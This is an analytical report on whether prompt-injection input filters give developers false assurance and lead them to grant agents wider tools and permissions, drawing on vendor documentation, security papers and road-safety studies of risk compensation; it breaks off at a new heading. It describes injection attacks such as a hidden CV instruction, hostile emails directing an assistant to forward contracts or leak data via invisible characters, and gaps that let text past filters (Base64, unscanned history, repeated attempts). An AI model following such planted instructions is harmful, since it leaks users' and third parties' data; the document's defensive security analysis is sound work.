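# Whether input filters lead developers to give AI models more tools and privileges

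## Input filters, privileges and the claim being tested

An input filter is a classifier that checks text before a language model reads it and blocks, flags or passes it. Google, Microsoft and Meta all offer them to developers, and one of their main uses is to catch prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The industry calls input filters and similar automatic checks guardrails.

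A filter that stops some attacks should make an application safer. But a developer who trusts the filter may connect the model to more tools and data and let it act with less supervision, so any attack that still gets through can do more damage. Whether developers behave this way, and whether the extra damage exceeds what the filter prevents, depends on people as well as on the software.

### The parts of an application

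A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A developer who wants it to do office work surrounds it with ordinary software called the harness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines the harness as everything around the model except its reasoning: running tools, handling memory, and managing what goes into the prompt.

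An employee might ask a company's mailbox assistant whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the employee's question and a list of tools the model may call into a prompt. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox. The harness runs the search with some account's permissions, adds the emails it finds to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer. A language model that can call tools this way is an agent.

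By the second call, the prompt contains text from the developer, the employee and whoever wrote the emails, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, attributes this to how models work. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process marks some text as instructions and other text as data. David C gives the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the hostile text in material the application will later process instead of typing it into the application, which would be direct injection.

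The title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can properly fix SQL injection by making the database treat a form entry as data, whatever it contains. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a proper fix.

### What a filter reports

In the mailbox assistant, a filter can check the employee's question, the emails that the search tool returns, or both. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, lets developers choose any of these options. If a developer filters only the question, the emails go unchecked.

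At each point the filter typically computes a score. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives examples in which the text "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and explain something unsafe scores 1.000. Real emails fall in between, so someone has to set a threshold above which the filter reacts. Raising the threshold stops fewer innocent emails but increases the bypass rate, the share of attacks that the filter lets through.

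Commercial pressure pushes the threshold up. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the documentation for Google's filter, says the most sensitive setting may suit prompt injection where a miss would be critical. But it generally advises starting at the medium or high threshold to minimise false alarms, and it recommends the high threshold for Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant. A company that follows this advice lets more attacks through in exchange for fewer complaints from staff.

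A pass means only that the email's score fell below the filter's threshold. The documentation for *InjecGuard*, another detector, describes the score as the model's probability that the text is an injection, and a pass as text that "looks safe". Suppose, for illustration, that one email in 10,000 carries an attack and the filter misses a fifth of the attacks. About one passed email in 50,000 is then hostile. But an attacker can raise the share of emails that carry attacks, and may need only one to get through. Somebody who sends this company a hundred differently worded attacks gets about twenty of them past the filter at the same bypass rate.

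Filters also do not examine everything. Google Cloud states that Model Armor evaluates each prompt without the conversation history and does not decode text in encodings such as Base64. Meta's detector takes 512 tokens at a time, roughly 2,000 characters, so developers must split a long email and scan each piece.

Google and Microsoft both offer a filter mode that records a suspected attack but still passes the text to the model. In Microsoft's sample response for developers, the entry for an attack reads "detected: true" and "filtered: false". Google Cloud recommends starting in the recording mode and switching to blocking after studying the logs, which is sensible. However, a company using this mode can truthfully report that it has a filter even if the filter blocks nothing.

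### Privileges, and two versions of the mailbox assistant

Privileges are the tools, data and freedom to act without approval that a developer or user gives an agent. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, treats excessive privileges as a vulnerability in their own right. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* divides them into functionality (which operations the tools offer), permissions (what the account behind the tools can reach) and autonomy (whether a person must approve actions). A developer can set each independently, which makes it easy to describe two versions of the assistant.

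| | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Reads mail and drafts replies | Also sends mail, searches files and fetches web pages |
| Permissions | One employee's mailbox | That mailbox and all company files |
| Autonomy | The employee checks and sends every message | The assistant sends messages without asking |
| Where hostile text can come from | Incoming mail | Incoming mail, shared files and any web page it fetches |
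| How data can leave | In a draft that the employee sends | In outgoing mail, or inside the address of a web page it requests |

A hostile email that gets past the filter might carry hidden text telling the model to find the company's unsigned contracts and forward them. Only the wide assistant could do this, because the narrow one has no tools for searching the files or sending them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that an injection with little effect in a tightly confined agent can cause a serious leak in one with broad file access and stored credentials. It also cites the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that the danger rises sharply once an agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outside, as the wide assistant does.

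The narrow version is safer, but it can still be attacked. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an email and calendar assistant much like this one. It points out that a hostile email could make the model hide confidential details in a drafted reply using non-printing characters, which even a careful employee would not see before pressing send. A filter therefore has something to protect in both versions, but an attack it misses can do more harm in the broader one.

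### Input filters and action classifiers

Some of the best data on how people respond to guardrails is about action classifiers, which check what an agent is about to do, rather than input filters. For the mailbox assistant, an input filter would examine the supplier's email, and an action classifier would examine the proposed step "send this contract to this address".

Anthropic uses both an input filter and an action classifier in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, the agent asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode that hands most of those approvals to software. The input filter scans files, web pages and other tool results, and when it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the prompt and lets the text through. The action classifier then checks the riskier steps before they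 run. Anthropic deliberately gives this classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to post the project's passwords to a website, the classifier receives the tool call but not the file, and can block the call.

Input filters and action classifiers are not technically interchangeable. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a test by Mozilla.ai, notes that most guardrail models are trained on an agent's inputs and outputs. It found that the models it tried failed at judging tool calls, though one detector did well on injected emails. Their different effects on people matter more here. An action classifier takes over a person's job of approving steps, so switching it on widens the agent's autonomy by design. An input filter leaves the approval rules unchanged, so any widening has to come from a separate decision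 by the developer. Studies of action classifiers can therefore show how readily people hand over control. So can related studies of human approval, such as a test, reported by the programmer Simon Willison in August 2026, that slipped one dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers. Both kinds of study are weaker evidence about what a developer does after installing an input filter.

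### The claim in four links

The claim that filters backfire is a chain:

1. Having a filter makes developers feel safer.
2. The feeling exceeds the protection that the filter really gives. This is false assurance.
3. Because of the feeling, developers grant more privileges than they otherwise would. This is risk compensation, the taking of more risk because a protection is in place.
4. The added access raises the expected damage by more than the filter lowers it.

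These links don't always occur together. A developer might judge the filter's strength correctly, decide that it makes somewhat wider privileges acceptable, and be right, in which case there is compensation without error. Another developer might be badly overconfident in the filter but still keep the assistant's privileges narrow because nobody in the company wants it to send mail, so the false assurance does no harm. An assistant can also get wide privileges without anybody feeling safer, for example if a security department requires a filter before it approves the wide version.

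The last link concerns only damage. A company may knowingly accept more expected damage because an assistant with wider access saves its staff hours every week. That can be a reasonable choice, but it would still count as a case in which the added access increased expected damage by more than the filter reduced it.

The third link depends on the comparison in "than they otherwise would". Anthropic says its auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who had already switched off all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for users who had been carefully reviewing every action. The guardrail therefore reduces risk for the first group and may increase it for the second, and we can't tell which effect is larger from the number of people who use it.

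### Other reasons for broad privileges

Many agents would have wide access even without input filters. The most obvious reason is that they need it to be useful. An assistant has to search widely to answer "what is the status of Project A?", and it has to be able to send mail to tell regular collaborators about a holiday. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose designs that resist prompt injection by preventing agents from taking on arbitrary tasks, and they present this as a trade-off between security and usefulness.

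Restricting an assistant's access also takes work, which a team with a deadline may put off. Someone has to create a restricted account, build an approval screen and revise both whenever the assistant gains a feature. Anthropic calls sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off environment, safe but high-maintenance for this reason, and reports that many Claude Code users set blanket permission rules for convenience. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of permission systems for agents, Michael and Roesner (2026) recall the older finding that people grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, which can happen with or without an input filter.

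Sometimes an AI model gets access that nobody decided to give it. In OWASP's mailbox example, a developer wants an assistant that summarises mail and picks a ready-made plugin that can also send it. In another example, a plugin from an early trial stays connected after the team has moved to a better one. Finished products can offer even less choice. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in 2026 and found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

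Finally, developers may not know the danger. David C writes that even experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well, and that many security professionals assume it resembles SQL injection. A developer who has never heard of the attack will grant wide access with or without a filter, which counts against the claim. But a developer who has heard of it and thinks a product can fix it, as the right coding practice fixes SQL injection, may be falsely reassured by a filter. David C evidently has this second kind of developer in mind when he tells readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. However, his remarks are one expert's impression, and he gives no figures to support them.

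These explanations make it hard to learn much from a simple comparison of companies. If a survey found that agents with input filters have wider privileges than agents without them, risk compensation could be the cause. But the cause could also be ordinary prudence, since a team that has already decided to let its assistant send mail has more reason to buy a filter. An experiment could separate the two by giving comparable developers the same task, providing only some of them with a filter, and recording what access they grant.

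### What each kind of evidence can show

No known study has done this with developers and followed all four links, so the evidence has to be combined from several kinds of sources. Theory can be used to work out how much wider access must become before it cancels a filter's benefit, which is the fourth link, but not whether anyone goes that far. Experiments on risk compensation test the first and third links directly, but mostly with people wearing helmets or driving cars. The history of web application firewalls and other software protections is more relevant to developers, although few of those episodes had a comparison group. Measurements of detectors cover half of the second link, the real protection, but not how much protection developers believe they have. Usage data show what people actually let agents do, but mostly cover users rather than developers, and action classifiers rather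 than input filters. Case reports can show that a system had both a filter and excessive access when an attack succeeded, but they rarely reveal what access the developer would have granted without the filter.

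## Theory: when wider privileges cancel the filter's protection

Whether wider access costs more than a filter saves is partly a matter of arithmetic. The expected loss from prompt injection over a year is the product of four numbers:

expected loss = number of attacks × bypass rate × chance that a passed attack works × damage the agent can do

Suppose the narrow mailbox assistant, which only drafts replies, receives 200 hostile emails a year. Many attacks fail even without a filter, because the model doesn't follow the hidden instruction or the employee notices a strange draft. If one in ten succeeds and each success costs the company $1,000, the expected annual loss without a filter is 200 × 0.1 × $1,000, or $20,000. A filter with a 5% bypass rate cuts this to $1,000.

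### The break-even factor

If the developer then builds the wide assistant, which searches all company files and sends mail unsupervised, a successful attack costs more. The expected loss climbs back to $20,000 when each success costs $20,000, or 20 times the original damage. This multiple, the break-even factor, equals 1 divided by the bypass rate, because the filter multiplies the expected loss by the bypass rate. A filter with a 90% bypass rate saves this company only $2,000 a year, and damage about 1.1 times as large cancels that saving.

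Wider privileges also change other numbers in the formula, which can shrink the twenty-fold margin. The wide assistant reads shared files and web pages as well as mail, so it may meet three times as many attacks. No employee checks its messages, so an attack that gets past the filter may succeed twice as often. Together these changes divide the margin by six, so the damage from each successful attack can grow only 3.3-fold before the company is worse off than it was with the narrow, unfiltered assistant.

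This comparison assumes that the developer would have kept the assistant narrow without the filter. If the developer would have built the wide version anyway, the filter cuts the expected loss by 95%. If the developer adds privileges because of the filter, but only enough to double the possible damage, the expected loss still falls by 90%.

Two assistants with the same expected loss can also differ in how many incidents they have and how large those are. The narrow, unfiltered assistant has about 20 incidents a year at $1,000 each, while the filtered assistant at its break-even point has about one a year at $20,000. The company might find and fix the cause after two or three small incidents, but it would have no such warning before a single large one.

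### Repeated attempts

The formula treats every attack as a separate event that does its own harm. But an attacker who wants a particular set of contracts can keep trying until an email gets through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes the filter is 1 − (1 − bypass rate)^n. At a 5% bypass rate, this chance exceeds 50% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. At a 90% bypass rate, it reaches 99% after two attempts.

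The break-even factor shrinks when the attacker needs only one success. Suppose that every email that passes the filter works, and that stealing the contracts a second time does no further harm. An attacker who sends 14 emails is certain to succeed without the filter and has a 51% chance with it, so doubling the damage is enough to cancel the filter's benefit. For an attacker who sends 45, the factor is 1.1, no better than the 90% filter's factor against a single email.

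Real attempts are rarely independent, so assuming that they are can overstate or understate the risk. A classifier normally gives identical text an identical score, so a hundred copies of one blocked email all fail. A security team that notices a dozen blocked attacks from one sender may also block that sender. But an attacker who learns from each failure has better odds on the next attempt. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a paper on nuclear security, Bunn (2004) contrasts random hazards with intelligent people, who may think of an attack that the system's designers did not. He also argues that "effectiveness" means little without a specified threat, since guards who can beat three attackers may lose badly to ten. Likewise, a 5% bypass rate applies only to particular attacks, and a more skilled attacker may get through much more often.

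Independence matters just as much to a developer who stacks protections. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, a blog article, describes a car with two separate brake circuits. If each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. By the same reasoning, two filters with 5% bypass rates would together miss one attack in 400, so the break-even factor would be 400. But if their makers trained them on similar examples, they may miss the same emails, which would keep the factor close to 20.

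### What a pass tells the developer

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an email the filter has passed is hostile equals the number of hostile emails that pass divided by the total number that pass. The table shows this calculation for a million emails, assuming that one in 1,000 is hostile and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones.

| | 5% bypass rate | 90% bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
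| Hostile emails that the filter catches | 950 | 100 |
| Hostile emails that pass | 50 | 900 |
| Innocent emails that set off an alarm | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Innocent emails that pass | 989,010 | 989,010 |
| Hostile share of passed emails | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |

Before filtering, an email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile. That chance falls to about 1 in 20,000 if the better filter passes the email, but hardly changes if the worse one does.

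The developer may have trouble telling these filters apart in daily use. More than 99.9% of the emails that pass either filter are harmless. The better filter raises 10,940 alarms and the worse one 10,090, and most of both are false. The missed attacks would reveal the difference, but a leaked contract may go unnoticed. Months without a known incident are therefore weak evidence that a filter works, and a developer who treats them as strong evidence can easily gain false assurance. The developer can better measure the bypass rate by sending the filter known attacks and counting how many pass. Bunn recommends a similar test for guards, in which mock attackers try to break in.

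### Reasonable expansion and false assurance

A developer who knows that the bypass rate is 5% can sensibly give the assistant wider access. If the possible damage grows five-fold, the expected loss is still 75% lower than it was without the filter, and the assistant does more useful work.

A perfectly informed developer might even widen the model's privileges until the filter no longer reduces the expected loss at all. Let D be the possible damage, b the bypass rate, and c the number of attacks that would work without a filter. Suppose each doubling of D adds the same amount of useful work, so the work is worth a × ln D for some constant a. The developer then maximizes the value of the work minus the expected loss, a × ln D − c × b × D, by choosing D = a / (c × b). At that choice, the expected loss equals a, whatever the bypass rate is. When the bypass rate halves, the developer doubles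 the possible damage, so the company gets more useful work but the same expected loss.

The result depends on how quickly the gains from wider access diminish. If the work is worth a multiple of the square root of D, they diminish more slowly. Halving the bypass rate then leads the same developer to quadruple the damage, so the expected loss doubles. But if no further access is worth granting, D stays the same and a better filter reduces the loss.

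Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of the same trade-off among AI companies, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, in which competing firms can trade safety for performance. Competition can make firms give up all the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because each takes more risk to beat its rivals. Firms already at the limit of achievable performance cannot gain more by taking risks, so better safety technology always lowers their risk. The model can also produce a net increase in risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. An input filter may therefore do the most good for a careless developer who has already granted every useful privilege and has none left to add.

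False assurance is different because the developer overestimates the filter. Suppose a developer believes the bypass rate is 5% when it is 50%, and therefore lets the possible damage grow tenfold. The developer expects half the original loss but gets five times the original loss. The same expansion might have been a good decision if the filter had been as strong as the developer believed.

Only false assurance is a mistake by the developer, but expanding privileges can harm other people even when the developer judges the risk correctly. A supplier whose confidential prices leak from the company's files gains nothing from the assistant being more useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when the harm falls on third parties. In the logarithmic example above, a company that bears only a quarter of the damage would let D grow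 to four times the level it would accept if it bore all the damage. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else bears the harm.

### Extra layers and overcompensation

The idea that added protection can backfire predates language models. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could increase the danger in three ways. An extra component can disable all the others, as a traitor among the new guards might. People do less when they expect colleagues to do the job. And organizations that feel safer may take on more dangerous work, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

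His main example of overcompensation, which Farnam Street reprints, is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, worried that cold weather would slow a rubber seal in the booster rocket. Thiokol's four senior managers at first supported a delay, but all four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind the first. The cold disabled both seals. A developer worried about hostile emails might similarly relax after remembering the filter, without asking whether an email that could trick the model would also get past the filter.

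In explaining the launch decision, the official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on time, while Diane Vaughan blamed NASA's rules and engineering culture, which had come to treat risky operations as acceptable. Sagan finds both explanations incomplete, but we can't tell from a single launch what the managers would have done without a second seal.

Sagan's critics mostly accept that his mechanisms exist but question their strength. In his illustration of slackening, each new guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, which starts at 75%, so a force of six is useless. Bunn shows that if each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.95, the force's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100%. No public data showed which assumption was right. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, likewise contends that the pitfalls of redundancy had received too much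 emphasis. The same question of strength applies to overcompensation by developers. A filter with a break-even factor of 20 helps if they double the possible damage and backfires if they multiply it by 30, and theory alone is not enough to predict which they will do.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of all three mechanisms. Traitors among the guards made security backfire on their own, but neither slackening nor overcompensation did so alone. When the simulation included overcompensation, managers opened additional risky facilities when security looked adequate and cut back when they saw it falling, so security still reached its target. But the expansion left the system in a critical state, in which infiltration by insiders could easily bring security down. The managers' self-correction also depends on noticing the decline, which a developer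 may not do if their filter silently misses attacks.

Strict limits used instead of a filter have their own weakness, which is that people may work around them. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the usability expert Don Norman adds to Sagan's list the dedicated worker, who props open a locked door because it gets in the way of the job. Staff who find the narrow assistant too limited may likewise connect it to the company files on their own. In that case, a filter should be compared with limits that people partly ignore.

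### Protection that postpones failure

Some safety measures might do harm by working well for a while. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A kind bystander should refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall. They argue that safety measures for very powerful AI could be like the chalk, from four premises: a failure will happen; it will be worse the more powerful the system is when it first fails; safety measures increase the expected power at that point; and people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

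Cappelen and his co-authors discuss failures that kill at least 10,000 people, but their argument also applies to the mailbox assistant. Suppose that one attack arrives each week and succeeds if it passes the filter. After every week without an incident, the developer widens the assistant's access, which increases the damage a successful attack would do by a tenth of its original level. Without a filter, the first incident happens in the first week and does the original amount of damage. With a filter that misses 5% of attacks, the first incident happens in week 20 on average and does 2.9 times as much damage.

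Whether the filter has done harm depends on how the developer would have responded to an early incident without it. If the developer would have locked the assistant down for good, the filter has increased the loss from one unit to 2.9. If the developer would have carried on, the loss without the filter would have been 20 units over those 20 weeks, and the filter has prevented most of it.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection. In it, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack is larger, but doing so is plainly right. They reply that later AI disasters are not certain, and that an early, smaller one might prompt people to take precautions. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on how well people learn from small failures. Developers can also learn from blocked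 attacks in their own logs and from other companies' incidents, which harm them much less.

As the assistant gains privileges, a better filter would make it safer overall only if the bypass rate fell faster than the possible damage rose. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can improve that fast, because fallible people have to build and run every safeguard and each step towards perfection is harder than the last. They compare this to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.

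A more promising reply is to limit the damage a failure can do. The three philosophers warn that such measures are imperfect and may also delay failure, but they allow that handles on the rock, which help the climber up and let her break her fall, could be a great idea. A developer can improve on the handles by fixing which files an assistant can reach and which messages need approval. If those limits stay the same after the filter is added, a later failure is no worse than an early one, and the argument no longer applies.

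The argument also doesn't establish that filters make developers widen access. Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary precautions such as door locks, because locking a door does not make burglars more dangerous. A filter is like chalk rather than a lock only if it leads to wider privileges, so anyone who applies the argument to filters has to establish the third link of the claim separately. A commenter on the paper on the forum LessWrong objected that the main safety proposal for advanced AI is to pause, which the analogy fits poorly. Keeping an assistant's privileges narrow is a similar safety measure because it also stops the climb.

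### Cheap rollback and moral hazard

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, propose that permission for an agent to act should carry instructions for undoing the action, so that even another company's agent can reverse it. They warn that this could create moral hazard among agent developers. A developer has to decide how confident an agent must be about a user's wishes before it acts without asking, and frequent questions annoy users. If software quietly cancels mistaken payments and tries again, the developer may lower the required confidence and let the agent guess more often. The developer gets a smoother product, while others deal with the reversals and suffer any lasting harm.

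Rollback lowers the damage per mistake, so it also has a break-even factor. If it reverses 80% of the damage from an average mistake, the agent can make five times as many mistakes before the benefit is gone. But the recoverable share varies widely. Software can cancel a pending payment, but no protocol can undo an inappropriately read email, as Bhatia and Neuman point out. Rollback would therefore do little about the mailbox assistant's main danger, a leaked contract. A developer who let the assistant guess more because most of its mistakes were easy to fix could end up with more leaks.

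Bhatia and Neuman call the effect a hypothesis they have not measured, and they note that researchers still debate risk compensation even in the fields where the idea began. Letting an agent guess can also be reasonable. People overwhelmed by prompts approve too much, so asking them less about reversible steps may leave them more attention for irreversible ones. Bhatia and Neuman's design allows for this by requiring more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse.

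They also want each rollback to count permanently against the reputation of the agent that caused it, even when the reversal worked perfectly. They model this on aviation, where safety programs record near misses in which nobody was hurt. Whenever a company discovers that its filter missed an attack, it could likewise count the miss as a reason to reconsider the assistant's privileges, even if the attack did no harm.

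## Experiments and field studies of people given a protection

Much of the research on risk compensation began with cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied safety features the US government made compulsory in the 1960s, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Using accident data going back to 1947, he projected how many people would have died on the roads without the rules, and found that about as many had died with them. He was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

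Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety for what he called driving intensity, which includes speed, thrills and recklessness. A seat belt makes a crash at any given speed less dangerous for the driver, so the driver can go faster at the same personal risk, which puts people outside the car in more danger. The theory predicts that drivers will give up some of the added safety, but not how much. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, by an economist who heard Peltzman first present the work, adds that arriving sooner is a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out.

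The finding depends heavily on the projection of how many people would have died without the rules, which nobody can observe. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and pointed to other data in which the standards reduced deaths. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) ran the basic model on a richer data set and found that the rules had saved lives, with little or no sign that drivers had compensated for them.

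Later studies often found effects in between. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes a study by Crandall and Graham that extended the data to 1981 and accounted for more influences, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. The study found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Belted drivers may have caused the rise by taking more risks, but Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes.

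### Wilde's target level of risk

In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to stay near a target level of risk, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. A safety device lowers the risk they feel, so they act less carefully until the felt risk returns to the target. Under this theory, accidents fall permanently only if people become willing to accept less risk. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, say the target depends on the benefits and drawbacks of behaving cautiously and of behaving dangerously.

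Supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Wilde attributes this to drivers feeling in greater danger and taking more care until they got used to the change. That is good evidence that people respond to the risk they feel. But the switch did not make the roads themselves safer, so the return to the old accident rate is weak evidence about whether drivers would cancel out the benefit of a device that did.

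Leonard Evans looked in records of deaths going back to 1900 for the stability that Wilde's theory predicts and did not find it, according to *An investigation of risk compensation* (Deckers, 2015). Evans also noted that some types of road have more accidents than others, which would be surprising if drivers everywhere aimed for the same level of risk. O'Neill and Williams compared the theory to the belief that the earth is flat. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the rate of car deaths in the United States fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010.

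Nobody has a way to measure the target level of risk separately from the accidents it is supposed to explain, so it is hard to see what death rate would count against the theory. If deaths fall, a defender can reply that the target fell too, or that people took their extra risks somewhere other than the road. It seems reasonable to accept that people sometimes compensate, but not that they always compensate completely.

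Even complete compensation would not make a filter harmful, because a developer who followed Wilde's theory would stop widening the assistant's privileges once the risk returned to its level before the filter. The developer would go further only if more access brought large gains, as in the earlier square-root example, or if they overrated the filter. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg that covers the second case, false assurance. Klebelsberg distinguishes how safe people are from how safe they feel, and holds that a measure reduces safety when it increases the feeling of safety more than actual safety.

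### When people compensate

In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund set out four conditions that make risk compensation more likely. The table applies them to a developer who adds a filter to the mailbox assistant.

| Hedlund's condition | Does a developer with a filter meet it? |
|---|---|
| The person notices the protection | Usually, because the developer installs it and sees its alarms. Less so if a platform switches it on by default. |
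| It affects the person | Partly. The developer deals with false alarms and may get the blame for a leak, but the company and its suppliers suffer most of the damage. |
| The person has a motive to change | Usually. Wider access makes the assistant more useful and saves building an approval screen. |
| The person is free to change | It varies. A lone programmer can grant anything, while a bank's developers may need the security department's consent. |

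Ordinary computer users often fail the first two conditions. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, observe that antivirus software mostly works out of sight, and that people whose spam filter never touches their own mail may not realise it is protecting them. They also cite an experiment in which people ignored security warnings on a researcher's laptop because any harm would come to the researcher's computer. A developer whose assistant handles other people's files is in a similar position. However, a developer who doesn't care about the damage had little reason to limit the assistant's access before adding a filter, and so has little caution to give up.

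That fits a proposal by the traffic researcher Rune Elvik, which Vrolix summarises. People who have changed their behaviour because of a danger are more likely to change it back when the danger shrinks. For example, drivers who slowed down for a narrow road speed up when the road is widened. By this reasoning, input filters should most affect developers who limited an assistant's tools and privileges because they were worried about prompt injection. Developers who limited them because nobody asked for more, or who never worried at all, should react less.

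Elvik also proposes that people compensate more for measures that make an accident less likely, such as anti-lock brakes, than for measures that make it less harmful, such as airbags. An input filter is more like the brakes, because it reduces the number of successful attacks, while restricting which files the assistant can reach is more like an airbag. One explanation for the difference is that a driver can feel that the brakes have improved, but an airbag does nothing until the crash. A filter gives misleading feedback, since the developer sees the attacks it blocks but not the ones it misses.

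The evidence for Elvik's distinction is mixed. A study of Oslo taxi drivers supports it, but Peterson and Hoffer found that injury claims rose for cars newly equipped with airbags, relative to other cars. Maheshri and Winston also cite their 2006 study with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of both early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

### Taxis with better brakes

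Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer during an emergency stop. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl used anti-lock brakes to test Wilde's theory because the brakes had done well in trials but were not yet common. The theory implied that the brakes would have no lasting effect on accidents.

Two researchers spent several years studying a taxi fleet in Munich. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, and the others were the same make and otherwise identical. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to react quickly to avoid a collision. This is some of the strongest evidence for compensation, because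 the researchers recorded the driving as well as the accidents. It doesn't establish that the drivers cancelled the brakes' benefit exactly, since random variation could have hidden a modest reduction in accidents.

In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis travelling between the city and the airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others. At 80 kilometres an hour, that is about 13 metres closer. But the researchers said that dense traffic and differences between the drivers and cars had probably affected the results.

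Accident totals alone can mislead researchers about whether drivers take more risks when given a protection. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A simpler explanation for the increase than greater risk-taking is that a car that stops quickly gives the driver behind less time to react. But because the two effects nearly cancel, the total makes it look as if drivers responded to the brakes by taking more risks. A study of filters that counted only incidents would have the same problem, so it would also need to record what access developers granted.

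A Canadian experiment with 81 drivers may be the most relevant to software. Drivers who saw a demonstration of the extra control that anti-lock brakes give went faster around a curve, accelerated faster and braked harder than the others. If developers are similar, what a vendor shows them about a filter could affect the tools and privileges they give a model as much as the filter itself does. A demonstration of the filter blocking ten attacks in a row would make it look strong without showing how well it works against an attacker who adapts.

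### Before and after a protection

Results can also depend on whether people have done the task without the protection. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts around a track. They found no difference in speed between a group wearing seat belts and a group not wearing them, but people who first drove without a belt and then put one on went faster.

In a follow-up in the Netherlands, drivers who normally refused to wear seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request and drove real cars on a motorway. With the belts on, they drove faster, followed more closely and braked later, according to *Does Feeling Safe Make Us More Reckless*, Geller's look back at this research in ISHN. A later study of people who had newly taken up seat belts found that some of the change lasted.

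This suggests looking for compensation when a developer adds a filter to an existing assistant. A developer who starts a new project on a platform with a built-in filter never feels safer than before, and may regard the filter as part of the platform. However, people who try both conditions may guess what the experimenter is looking for, which could exaggerate the effect.

Geller is convinced that risk compensation is real but does not think it cancels the benefit of protective equipment. American football players take more risks in pads and helmets but still suffer far fewer injuries than they would without them. Econlib mentions a similar result from NASCAR racing, where a compulsory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race went up.

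### The roofing experiment

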